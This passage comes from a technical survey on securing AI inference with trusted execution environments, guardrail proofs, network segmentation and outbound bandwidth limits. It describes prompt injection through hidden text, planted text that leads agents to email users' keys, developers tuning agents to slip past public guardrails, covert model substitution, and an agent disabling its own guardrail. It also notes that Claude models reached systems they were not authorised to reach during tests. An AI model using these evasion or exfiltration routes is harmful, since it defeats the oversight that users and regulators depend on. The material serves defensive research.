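The reply therefore has to stay inside the TEE until the filter has approved it. One way to ensure this is to put the model, the filter and the code that encrypts replies in the same measured image, and to give the user's session key only to the encryption code. The host can then drop a reply but can't obtain an unfiltered one. If the KMS also releases the key that decrypts the weights only to an image that contains the filter, an intruder who removes the filter can't load the model.

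The measurement also has to cover everything that affects the filter's decisions, including its threshold and the weights of any model it uses. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) warns that a start-up option or configuration setting can change what a program does without changing its code. Z considers such gaps perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, since an intruder who finds one doesn't need to break any cryptography.

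Some checks on the input can run outside the TEE if an auditor can repeat them. Bicakci designed a system for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. An applicant might hide instructions in white text that tell the model to give full marks, so a program outside the TEE strips out hidden content and records hashes of the original file and the cleaned version. The program always produces the same output from the same file, so an auditor can rerun it and compare the hashes. Repeating the check is harder with a chatbot, because its operator may have promised to delete the prompts.

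### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues built their proof-of-guardrail system for people who use someone else's AI agent, a program in which a language model plans tasks and uses tools to carry them out. The agent's developer claims that a safety filter, or guardrail, checks the agent's work. Users can't inspect the agent to check this because the developer keeps its instructions secret.

The system runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, so users have to trust Amazon. It works as follows.

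1. The developer starts an enclave from a public image. The image contains a wrapper program, which includes the guardrail and its settings, and Amazon's system measures it.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so the developer can keep it secret.
3. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs through the guardrail. A small server inside the enclave is the agent's only route to a language model, and the guardrail sits in that server.
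4. The wrapper hashes the user's input together with the reply and requests an attestation report containing the hash.
5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the published wrapper, and hashes the input and reply to see whether they match the report.

A match shows that the approved wrapper produced this reply to this input. The wrapper has to hold each reply back until the guardrail has checked it. Many chatbots show a reply word by word as the model writes it. Jin and colleagues turned this off to keep the guardrail simple, though they say filters for partial text would also work.

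In tests of the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, verification caught an altered reply in all 100 trials, as it did the altered guardrail code and reports mentioned earlier. Hashes and signatures should catch such changes, so these results mainly show that the software performs the checks correctly.

The enclave made each step 25 to 38% slower, which the paper attributes to extra encryption and network relays.

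| Step | Without a TEE | In the enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Writing a reply, safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Fact check with Loki | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Writing a reply, factual test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Producing a report takes an extra tenth of a second, which a person chatting with an agent would hardly notice. The cost rose more sharply, from $0.0104 an hour for a small machine that can run OpenClaw without a TEE to $0.192 for a machine that can run the enclave, 18.5 times as much. The enclave needs a larger machine because it keeps its whole operating system and all its software in memory. The ratio would be smaller for a service that already needs a large server.

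### How much the proof tells a user

Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught 54% of the unsafe cases in the study. The other 46% would get through, each with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. Of the cases it marked as unsafe, 41% were safe. The fact checker caught 81% of false answers but rejected 39% of true ones.

A dishonest developer can deliberately train or adjust an agent to get misleading answers past the guardrail, because the guardrail has to be public for users to check its measurement and the developer can test the agent against a private copy. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting valid proofs that the guardrail ran. They want users to insist on guardrails that researchers have tested and attacked in public, and they warn developers not to advertise the proof as evidence of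 safety.

The proof also didn't cover the filter model. The wrapper called Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, an outside service that offers many models, and the agent's own model, GPT-5.1, also ran elsewhere. The measured code determines which service the wrapper contacts, and a certificate check can confirm that it reached that service. But nobody measured the weights the service ran. If the service ran a weaker classifier under the same name, the user would still receive a valid proof.

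In a demonstration on the messaging app Telegram, a user asked an agent whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the agent said no. The signed hash covered only the reply, so the report proved that the agent had given this answer but not what the question was. A dishonest developer could therefore present a genuine "no" from one conversation as the answer to a different question.

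The private agent is a more serious risk because it runs inside the enclave with the wrapper. OpenClaw can run code, and if a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent run its own commands in the enclave, the agent could disable the guardrail after Amazon's system has measured it. Later reports would still contain the original measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only text, such as prompts, and no executable code.

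*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger barrier. Its system, Omega, uses privilege levels that AMD's processors offer inside a CVM. The agent runs at the lowest level, and the program that enforces the rules runs above it, in memory the agent can't reach. The agent has no network access of its own, so it has to go through this program to use a tool or contact another agent.

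Tests of Omega used planted text to try to trick agents into harmful actions, such as emailing a user's secret keys to a stranger. Between 90 and 100% of these attacks succeeded without Omega's rules, and none succeeded with them. One of the five types of attack failed only because the rules require the user to confirm the action, so that result depends on the user noticing the problem. Each rule check took about 40 milliseconds. The prototype did not yet use the processor's privilege levels, so the tests show that the rules blocked forbidden tool calls, but not that Omega can withstand an agent that attacks the program enforcing them.

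### Detecting a substituted model

A provider can save money by secretly serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises, such as a smaller model or a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a customer could detect this from the outside.

Classifiers trained to distinguish the replies of four models from those of their quantized copies were 48.7 to 51.7% accurate, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% with classifiers that distinguished entirely different models. Asking the model what it is doesn't work either. At best, the models correctly gave their family name, and a provider can instruct a model to give a different one. A statistical comparison of many replies detected quantization in fewer than 20% of trials for the smaller models.

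A dishonest provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to the cheap model, or by sending the real model any prompt that looks like a test. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each token works better, but several providers don't reveal them. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes another outside test, for services that pass requests to other companies' models. The test compares a service's behaviour with a reference fingerprint of the claimed model and estimates what share of requests went to a substitute.

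Attestation avoids these statistical problems. The measured program hashes the weights when it loads them and includes the hash in the report. A quantized copy has different bytes, so its hash differs even if its answers are almost identical. The customer needs a trustworthy hash of the genuine model for comparison, and the provider has to agree to run the model in a TEE. An outside test remains useful when the provider refuses.

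The program also has to hash the right data. Gloria Z warns that two different models could pass as the same one if the program hashes the weights too early in loading, or doesn't fix the order in which it hashes them. If it quantizes the model after hashing, for example, the hash doesn't show which version answers the user.

### Attested audits and property claims

A hash identifies a model but doesn't show how well it behaves. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) links the hash to a test score. The model provider sends its encrypted weights to a TEE, and an auditor sends the encrypted test questions and the test code. Neither side sees the other's material, so the provider can't train its model on the questions. The TEE runs the test and releases only an overall score, with a signed report that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the code.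 The report goes into a public log.

When a user later sends a prompt, a TEE loads the model and stops if the model's hash doesn't match the audited model's hash. Each reply comes with a report that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the score. An operator therefore can't pass the audit with one model and serve another.

The prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights on Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. If a provider wants to serve the full model but only the quantized version fits in the audit TEE, the TEE can also attest that it made the quantized version from the full model. The two may still score differently. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the quantized model scored 51.4% and the full one 58.9%, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could process at once.

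The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of running the model on a GPU. Its price table implies a ratio of about 48, with 100,000 tokens costing $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. The 21.7 figure matches the cost on an ordinary CPU server without an enclave, which was $2.61. Using a CPU instead of a GPU thus multiplies the cost by about 22, and the enclave roughly doubles it again. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference. Other researchers have since measured slowdowns on such GPUs that are mostly well below 50%, which suggests that it could cost less.

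*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses Intel SGX to attest a wider range of claims. One report can show which data and settings produced a model, another how accurate the model was on a given test set, and a third which model produced a particular output from a particular input. Together, these reports can show that an answer came from a model with a known training history and test score.

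Such reports added little time to long jobs, at most about 2% for analysing a dataset and less than 0.4% for training or testing a model. For a single answer, the overhead ranged from 40 to 3,955% because the models were tiny. The smallest needed 0.75 milliseconds per answer, while the hardware took about 29 milliseconds to sign a report. A faster method is to have the TEE create a signing key, attest that key once, and use it to sign each answer. Judging by the measured times, this would reduce the overhead to between 17 and 117%. Large language models take seconds to answer, so even a full report for each reply would add relatively little time.

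*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) adapts these ideas to large language models on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. Its reports can cover fine-tuning, quantization and chat sessions. For a chat, the report includes a hash of the whole conversation, since earlier messages affect the next reply.

Training data posed a problem because it may not fit in the TEE's memory. The program reads records from a disk in random order, and the host could change a record after the TEE has hashed the dataset. The TEE therefore hashes each record as it reads it, together with the record's position in the dataset. It multiplies these hashes and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. The result is the same whatever order the records are read in. For example, toy hashes of 3, 5 and 7 multiply to 105 in any order, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by the prime 11. If the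 host supplies the wrong record, the result changes.

| Work | What a report ties together | Hardware | Added time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Guardrail, input and reply | AWS Nitro Enclaves | 25 to 38% more time per step; about 98 ms per report |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Model, test and score; later also prompt and reply | AWS Nitro Enclaves | 2.2 times the cost of an ordinary CPU server |
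| Duddu and colleagues | Training data and model; model and accuracy; or input, model and output | Intel SGX | Up to about 2% for long jobs; 40 to 3,955% for single answers |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Similar claims for language models, including chat history | Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 | Under 11% for common operations; far more for some data processing |

The order-independent hash accounts for the exception in the last row. When the data stayed on disk, analysing a collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332, an increase of 74%. When the data was in memory, the increase was about 0.02%.

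### Checking AI use without reading it

A regulator may want to confirm that a company runs its models only with certain filters, without collecting everyone's conversations. In an essay written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, Gloria Z proposes building on private inference services, whose attestation reports users' apps already check. A regulator could request the same reports and review the code behind them.

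The approved code would send every prompt through safety classifiers and add a summary of each job to a tamper-evident log. Flagged conversations would go to a second protected system, which would decide what to do under its own privacy rules. Omega similarly logs each tool call an agent makes and whether the rules allowed it. Bodea and colleagues suggest that regulators could use these logs to check whether agents had stayed within their limits.

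Gloria Z also points out that a report in such a scheme covers only one CVM, and the host can start another on the same machine with a different model and no filters. To catch this, the regulator would have to account for all the computing power in the data centre, and nobody has a settled method for doing so. The essay's example has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second. An operator that hid 1% of this capacity would have 10^17 operations per second. In just under four months it could perform 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by MIRI.

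Meters for electricity and network traffic could make cheating harder. The regulator could also demand a quick calculation on the declared weights, which a GPU can finish in time only if it already has them in memory. But the essay says it is unclear how precise these methods can be without exposing private data.

Someone also has to decide which measurements go on the approved list. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the grant agency keeps the list itself, because it would be setting the standard for its own conduct. He recommends giving the list to an independent body, such as a regulator or a group of organisations.

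The operator's and vendors' control over the hardware is harder to remove. Under a treaty, the company or government being inspected would own the machines and could open them to attack the chips. Inspectors can't examine most chip designs or follow the chips through manufacturing. The chip makers also control the root keys, and governments are unlikely to accept this if all the chip makers are based in one country. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem. She still favours developing TEEs for this purpose, partly because companies that sell private AI services already have a commercial reason to fix many of the flaws.

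## What does network segmentation add?

Attestation covers one machine at a time, but an intruder who controls an AI server's host can use its network connection to attack the gateway, the KMS or the machines that build the software. Network segmentation divides a network into zones and blocks all traffic between them except what each machine needs for its job. This limits which machines the intruder can reach and where the intruder can send stolen data.

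RAND (2024) gives two examples of break-ins that spread across a network. The attackers who took customer data from the retailer Target first broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used the contractor's access to get into Target's network. A heating contractor has no need to reach customer records, so a well-segmented network would give it no route to them. In RAND's second example, intruders at the Sands hotel company started on a poorly protected test server and used a senior engineer's stolen credentials to reach the rest of the network. The Hugging Face intruder also used stolen credentials to spread to other clusters.

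### Where to enforce the rules

A server can run its own firewall, software that drops forbidden traffic. Like other software defences on the host, it fails once an intruder controls the operating system or the hypervisor. A firewall can restrain a compromised host only if it runs on equipment that the host can't reconfigure.

The switch that the server's network cable plugs into can assign the cable's port to a zone and drop all traffic to other zones, whatever the server sends. The rule should depend on the port rather than the sender address, which the host can fake. Switches are worse at separating virtual machines on the same server, because the host labels their traffic and can swap the labels.

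A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. It can apply more detailed traffic rules than most switches, and it keeps applying them after an intruder takes over the server's main operating system. But some DPUs accept settings from the server they are plugged into. The operator has to turn this off, or the intruder can change the rules without breaking into the DPU.

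Customers who rent machines usually set their rules in the cloud provider's network layer. An intruder can't change these rules from inside a rented virtual machine. If the provider enforces them in the hypervisor, an intruder who escapes from the virtual machine may be able to remove them. If the provider enforces them on a separate card, as Amazon does with Nitro, the intruder has to break into the card as well.

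| Where the rule runs | What an intruder on the host must still break | Other ways around the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall on the host | Nothing | None needed |
| Switch | The switch's software or an administrator's account | Swapped labels on traffic from virtual machines |
| DPU | The DPU's software or an administrator's account | Settings the host can change; a second network card |
| Cloud network layer | The provider's separate network card, if it has one | A stolen cloud account that can edit the rules |

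Network equipment has flaws too. RAND notes that attackers have exploited vulnerabilities in Fortinet's remote-access products to get into private networks within days of a patch.

The rules may also contain mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment had let the models reach the internet.

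### The zones of an inference cluster

The clinic's letter passes through only some of the machines in a data centre. The others supply the software and keys or manage the hardware, and few of them need to exchange data with each other.

| Zone | Traffic it needs | What an intruder there could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Public gateway | Requests from the internet; prompts to the inference machines | Account data, and any prompts it decrypts |
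| Inference machines | Prompts, software images, encrypted weights, and a key at start-up | Prompts and weights that no TEE protects |
| GPU interconnect | Data between GPUs working on the same model | Weights and intermediate results on unencrypted links |
| KMS | Key requests from attested machines; a few administrators | The use of keys that decrypt the weights |
| Build system | Source code and tools coming in; finished images going out | A way to put code on every server |
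| Management network | Commands from administrators to the servers' controllers | Control of the servers' firmware and power |

The gateway is the most exposed zone because anyone on the internet can contact it. It needs a route to the inference machines but not to the KMS, the build system or the management network.

The GPU interconnect needs separate treatment because it is so fast. At 400 Gbit/s, a terabyte of weights takes 20 seconds to cross it. Connections between GPU servers often use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write agreed parts of another's memory without involving the other machine's operating system. This traffic bypasses any software firewall on that machine. If the interconnect also reached less guarded machines, an intruder could quickly copy the weights to one of them and try to send them out of the network from there.

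The KMS can refuse requests from the wrong part of the network even if their credentials are valid. Anthropic lists such a control for sensitive resources in its February 2026 risk report. The control is meant to make stolen credentials useless on an attacker's own machines, although they may still work from an approved location.

People can also misuse a route the operator has allowed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how contractors at data-labelling companies obtained an access key in April 2026 through a flaw in a data-collection platform. For about two weeks, they could reach several models through the labelling companies' environment, but they did not get the weights.

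The build system has to fetch source code and tools, often from the internet. It can put finished images in a store that the inference machines download from, so it needs no direct connection to those machines. But a malicious image would reach them by the same permitted route. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that if malware is present when operators save a template for build machines, every machine made from that template will be infected.

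### Controllers that can rewrite firmware

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer that runs even when the main processor is off. Administrators use it to remotely restart a crashed server, reinstall its operating system or update its firmware. An intruder who takes over the controller can do the same, and malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system.

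In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed such a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in AMI's MegaRAC, controller software that several server makers use. An attacker who could reach the controller's management interface could bypass its login, then control the server remotely, install malware, alter firmware or keep the machine restarting indefinitely. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. In June 2025, CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

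A separate management network keeps outsiders away from this interface. But an intruder who already controlled the host could exploit the MegaRAC flaw through the controller's internal connection to the server, without crossing the management network, so operators still had to install AMI's fix.

The network that servers use when they start up needs similar protection. RAND cites PixieFail, a set of flaws in widely used start-up firmware that let an attacker on the same local network run code on a machine. Many vendors used the firmware in their products and each had to issue its own fix, so the flaws became public before every vendor had fixed them.

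Because the server's BIOS is outside a CVM's trusted computing base, a CVM should still protect the clinic's letter if an intruder alters it.

### A TEE with one way out

A TEE can have far fewer connections than an ordinary server. A Nitro Enclave, for example, has no network card and reaches outside services only through the rented machine that started it, subject to an allow list. A CVM usually has an ordinary virtual network card, so its operator has to set up a comparable restriction.

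An allow list that is too broad undoes much of this benefit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the list for a Nitro Enclave may permit too much from the start, or may become outdated as the enclave's software changes. For example, an old version may have sent logs to a service that the new version doesn't use. If nobody removes that service from the list, an intruder who takes over the new version can still send data there.

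Entries for large cloud services are also risky. Suppose the list allows the cloud's storage service because the loader fetches encrypted weights from it. The thief can open an account with the same service, and a rule that checks only the service's address would let the loader upload decrypted weights to the thief's storage. The operator needs a rule that also checks who owns the storage. Anthropic says it uses the cloud's own policy system to stop anyone from writing model weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

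With Nitro, the program that applies the allow list runs on the rented machine, outside the enclave. The list can restrain a faulty or hijacked program inside the enclave, but an intruder who controls the rented machine can rewrite the list. If the intruder also controls the program inside the enclave, the operator has to rely on rules in the cloud's network layer.

### Limits on outgoing bandwidth

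An inference service needs at least one route to the outside to return answers, but the operator can limit how much data leaves by that route. A tight limit makes a large model slow to copy out. One terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 Gbit/s and about 9 days at 10 Mbit/s.

A limit on outbound bandwidth protects weights much better than it protects prompts. At 10 Mbit/s, 1.25 megabytes can leave every second, enough for 250 prompts of 5 kilobytes each.

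| What the intruder sends | Size | Time at 10 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 9.3 days |
| Weights compressed to a quarter of their size | 250 GB | 3.3 minutes | 2.3 days |
| One million prompts | 5 GB | 4 seconds | 67 minutes |
| One prompt | 5 kB | 4 microseconds | 4 milliseconds |
| One AES-256 data key | 32 bytes | 0.03 microseconds | 26 microseconds |

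The second row matters because a thief may accept a quantized copy that works slightly less well. The last row shows why the limit can't replace good key management. A thief who has already copied the encrypted weights from a storage service needs only the data key, which is far too small for the limit to stop. RAND makes a similar point about algorithmic insights, the ideas behind a model's design and training, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

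The times in the table apply if the intruder can use all of the permitted bandwidth. Customers' answers take up some of it, but the operator has to leave spare capacity for busy periods, and a patient intruder could use that capacity at quiet times. The limit therefore works best with monitoring that compares outgoing traffic with the number of answers the service produces.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal, suggests capping the total amount of data that inference servers can ever send. If the cap were smaller than the model, even an intruder who controlled all the servers couldn't get the full weights out. Whether this is feasible depends on how much data the service has to send for its normal work.

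Text uses little bandwidth. If a group of servers produces 5,000 tokens per second at four bytes each, it sends 20 kilobytes per second and would need about 580 days to send a terabyte. A hundred such groups running the same model would together send a terabyte in less than six days. An intruder who controlled them all could take a different hundredth of the weights from each, so a cap on how much data each group can send would have to be much lower than the size of the model. Images make a cap harder to set because a one-megabyte image uses as much bandwidth as 250,000 of these tokens.

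### What Anthropic and RAND have published

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put "preliminary" limits on the outgoing bandwidth of the environments that hold its model weights. It expected to lower the limits until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, even for a thief who had broken into much of its other infrastructure. The system can also block unusual traffic when it detects it. In an accompanying report, Anthropic describes the control as experimental and says that the work made it examine how data was leaving its systems. It also mentions work to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls generally. An exception to a bandwidth limit could give a thief a fast way to get the weights out, so the operator has to protect each exception separately.

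The report does not give the bandwidth limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. By February 2026, Anthropic was describing the weights as "multi-terabyte", and each terabyte would take about nine days to transfer at 10 Mbit/s. The company's August risk report lists bandwidth limits and segmentation among ten security controls. According to ai.rud.is, the public version hides caveats about six of the ten without identifying them. Anthropic states that these protections do not cover nation-state attackers with new attack methods or insiders who have access to the systems that process the weights.

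The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about limiting the output of systems that can access the weights. Some considered it an extremely useful defence that need not hinder normal work, while others thought it would be ineffective and seriously disrupt legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because the effect of a limit depends on the size of the model and the type of service. A limit that suits a text service with a very large model might be useless for an image service with a small one.

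For its highest security level, RAND calls for keeping weights on a network with no outside connection, except when they are in production use. The exception is large because customers expect an online service to be available at all times. RAND recommends developing special hardware that would hold the weights and offer only a narrow interface for running the model. In 2024, it judged that no organisation could yet reach the highest level.

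In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much they slowed its staff, though it had not concentrated on matching physical security. It now plans to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". If those systems serve customers, they will still need a connection to carry prompts in and answers out.

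That route could carry stolen data disguised as answers. The same roadmap describes a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic says the prototype is meant to protect the integrity of the outputs, but such a check could also make it harder for an attacker to send out pieces of the weights in place of answers.

### What a hostile host can still do

Segmentation does not stop a host from reading its own memory. If the clinic's letter is in an ordinary virtual machine, the intruder can read it there without sending any traffic. Preventing this requires a TEE, and even then the host may learn something from the size and timing of the encrypted traffic.

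The host can also refuse to process the letter or drop the answer. The gateway can send the request to another server if the intruder hasn't taken over that one too. Segmentation makes a second takeover less likely, but strict rules can cause outages. If a server crashes and a faulty rule blocks its route to the KMS, it can't get the key to reload its model.

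## What does a valid attestation leave unproved?

The clinic's client can make all six checks on an attestation report and still send the patient's letter to the wrong machine. The report shows that a genuine processor loaded approved code. Even when the hardware works as designed, the report does not show where the machine is, that the encrypted connection ends at that processor, or that the code is free of faults and still in control. It also does not stop an observer from learning something from the encrypted reply.

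### Relay and diversion attacks

Many services use attested TLS, which sends the attestation report during the TLS handshake, the exchange of messages that opens an encrypted connection. The client and server exchange temporary public values, use them to compute a shared secret, and derive the keys for their traffic from that secret. The server then signs the handshake messages with a private key to show who it is. The attestation report authenticates the matching public key, as a certificate from a certificate authority does for an ordinary website.

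In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina describe how this worked in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. The client sent a 64-byte nonce, and the CVM created a new key pair for that one connection. The report's data field held the usual hash of the public key and the nonce.

In a diversion attack, the attacker steers the client to a different machine that runs the same approved code. The attestation report is genuine and comes from the machine the client is connected to, but the client meant to reach another one. According to slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source conference, this works because no certificate authority vouches for the server's identity and the measurement doesn't include the server's hostname, so the connection could end in another data centre.

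In a relay attack, the report comes from one machine and the traffic ends at another. The attacker has to control part of the network between the clinic and the service, as a hostile host does.

1. The clinic's client opens a connection and sends its nonce.
2. The attacker passes the nonce to a genuine CVM and gets back a valid report.
3. The attacker forwards the report to the client, but supplies its own temporary value for the key exchange. The client therefore computes a shared secret with the attacker.
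4. The attacker signs the handshake with the CVM's private key.
5. The client finds nothing wrong and sends the letter, which the attacker decrypts.

The attack on Cocos AI works only if the attacker has obtained the CVM's short-lived private key. Without it, the attacker can't produce the signature, and the client ends the handshake.

### Seven ways to bind the report

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, considered whether a different value in the report's data field might have prevented the attack. They examined seven candidates for a paper accepted at ESORICS, a European security conference, and found all seven insecure using ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical description of a protocol.

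| Content of the data field | Used in |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce, a random number in every handshake | Meta's Private Processing, before a change to its specification |
| A separate nonce for attestation | |
| The early exporter, a value TLS derives from the client's first message | |
| The server's public key | |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI up to v0.8.2; Contrast, by Edgeless Systems; a sample implementation from the Confidential Computing Consortium; Meta's updated specification |
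| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft |

A nonce alone gives little protection, because the attacker can pass it to any genuine CVM. Adding the public key forces the attacker to steal the private key too. The early exporter doesn't solve the problem, because it contains no secret that the client and the server share.

The analysis tests whether the client and the CVM agree on a secret. Suppose the client accepts a report while holding the secret x, and the CVM created that report while holding the secret y. The protocol is secure if x always equals y. Sardar and colleagues define three levels of this property:

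- At level 1, x and y are the shared secret from the key exchange.
- At level 2, they are the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages.
- At level 3, they are the key that encrypts the client's data, such as the letter.

Each level implies the ones below it. In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a March message to an IETF mailing list, Sardar (2026) reported that every binding and implementation analysed by then failed even level 1.

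The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) recorded the flaw in March 2026. Its entry, *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, covers only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel processors. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) also links the CVE number to Meta and Edgeless Systems, whose products use similar designs but aren't named in the NVD entry.

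### Does the attack need a broken TEE?

A TEE is supposed to keep the private key from attackers. Miladinovic and colleagues accept the analysis but object that an attacker must first break the TEE's memory isolation, "a non-trivial feat" on current hardware. They write that the protocol is secure if the key never leaves the TEE.

Sardar and his co-authors reply that a key can leak without a broken TEE. An operator might create the key outside the CVM and load it at run time, or faulty code inside the CVM might reveal it. In an IETF draft from September, Sardar and colleagues add that copying or rolling back a virtual machine could make it generate the same key twice, and that an attacker might guess a key made from poor random numbers. As an example of the second risk, they cite CVE-2025-62626, a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make some instructions report success while returning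 numbers that weren't random enough. The draft does not claim that this flaw exposed a key in any attested TLS product.

The objection is convincing if the attacker has broken into the machine that serves the clinic, because such an attacker could probably read the letter in memory and would gain little from a relay. Cocos AI also made a new key for every connection, so the attacker would have had to steal the key during the handshake.

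But even if the provider's own servers are secure, the attacker can break a different machine. If the approved image is public, they can run it on a server of their own, extract its keys with any equipment they like, and redirect the clinic's connection there. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) states that, for Contrast, the attacker has to intercept the connection and either forge reports or extract secrets from any one TEE machine under their physical control.

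Sardar and colleagues compare the severity score of CVE-2026-33697, 7.5 out of 10, with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for several attacks on the hardware, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the official record lists physical access and hardware side channels as ways to steal the key. In those cases, the relay depends on the kind of attack that received the lower scores.

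### Attesting after the handshake

The proposed fix is to finish the handshake first and then attest, using a value that both sides derive from the session's shared secret. A toy key exchange shows why this stops a relay attack.

The client and the CVM agree on the numbers 5 and 23. The client picks the secret number 6 and sends 5^6 mod 23, which is 8. The CVM picks the secret number 15 and sends 5^15 mod 23, which is 19. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret. The client computes 19^6 mod 23, the CVM computes 8^15 mod 23, and both get 2.

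An attacker in the middle picks 3 and sends 5^3 mod 23, which is 10, to both sides. The client computes 10^6 mod 23 = 6, while the CVM computes 10^15 mod 23 = 5. The attacker knows both results but can't make them match when the numbers are as large as in real TLS. If the CVM's report contains a value derived from 5, the client rejects the report because it expects a value derived from 6. A stolen signing key doesn't help, since the attacker can't change the value inside a report that the processor has signed.

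Cocos AI adopted a design of this kind in version 0.9.0. In Oina and Miladinovic's *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, the client sends a nonce over the finished connection. Both sides feed it into the TLS exporter, a function that derives new values from the session's secrets. The CVM then puts the following in its report:

binding = H(public key || exported value)

The client must hold back the letter until it has checked the report, which takes an extra exchange of messages. Services with long connections may need to attest repeatedly anyway, so Sardar and colleagues argue that attestation during the handshake only adds complexity. Sardar had earlier proposed changing the server's handshake signature, which would achieve level 2. By September, the draft told developers to move urgently to attestation after the handshake.

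*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) recommends another method, which Van Lare's employer, Anjuna, sells. A service attests each TEE and gives a shared secret to those that pass. The TEEs then use the secret to authenticate their connections. Van Lare argues that a diverted connection would fail because the other machine never received the secret. However, a genuine TEE running the approved image elsewhere could pass attestation and receive the secret too, unless the service also checks which machine is requesting it. Attestation after the handshake stops relays but has the same limit, because a diverted client can still receive a valid report from the wrong machine.

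### How vendors and the IETF responded

Cocos AI acknowledged the problem publicly in February 2026. Its engineers wrote that "there is no cryptographic binding between the attestation evidence and the TLS session." After the redesign, Oina and Miladinovic announced that they had "fundamentally closed this vector". In August, Cocos AI published two more critical advisories about its handshake-based code. According to one, the software could accept an AMD report with an empty or missing data field, so nothing would tie the report to the client's nonce or the server's key.

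Edgeless Systems published its first advisory on relay attacks in July. According to the later record for Contrast, versions before 1.16.0 accepted a valid report with the expected measurements "regardless of which machine produced it". This implies 1.16.0 fixes the problem, but Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast as vulnerable in September. If the new version accepts only known machines, it shuts out a server the attacker owns, but that alone would not tie the report to the session.

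They gave Meta's system the same rating, even though its updated specification includes the server's public key. Trail of Bits had reviewed the system without finding the relay attack. According to Sardar, one of the firm's reviewers confirmed that the review used no formal methods such as ProVerif.

Privasys, another vendor, retired its handshake-based code on September 4 and switched to attesting after the handshake. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108269* (2026) records a critical flaw in versions of Privasys's client software before 0.5.0.

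The Confidential Computing Consortium's project archived its sample implementation in July. A day later, the IETF draft behind much of this work was withdrawn by its authors. A successor draft combines attestation during and after the handshake, while a rival draft relies on attestation afterwards. Sardar helped write the rival draft, so he has a stake in the outcome. According to SC Media, the IETF's SEAT working group is adding formal verification to its process.

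The September draft lists 14 published entries, three of which describe the same Cocos AI flaw. It lists another 26 under review, eight of them confirmed by developers, so more advisories may follow.

### Faults in the measured code

Attestation identifies code but does not show whether the code is sound. Allen and colleagues describe a trusted computer as one that aims to guarantee that a "correctly constructed" program does what it is told, but a badly constructed program gets an equally valid report.

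*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU routine that multiplies a matrix by a vector, a basic operation in AI models. The routine reserves a fixed amount of memory but never checks the input number that determines how much it writes there. If an attacker supplies a large enough number, the routine overwrites the address that tells the GPU where to continue, and the attacker can then make the GPU jump to other code. A hash of the routine would still match its reference value, because the attack doesn't change the routine's code.

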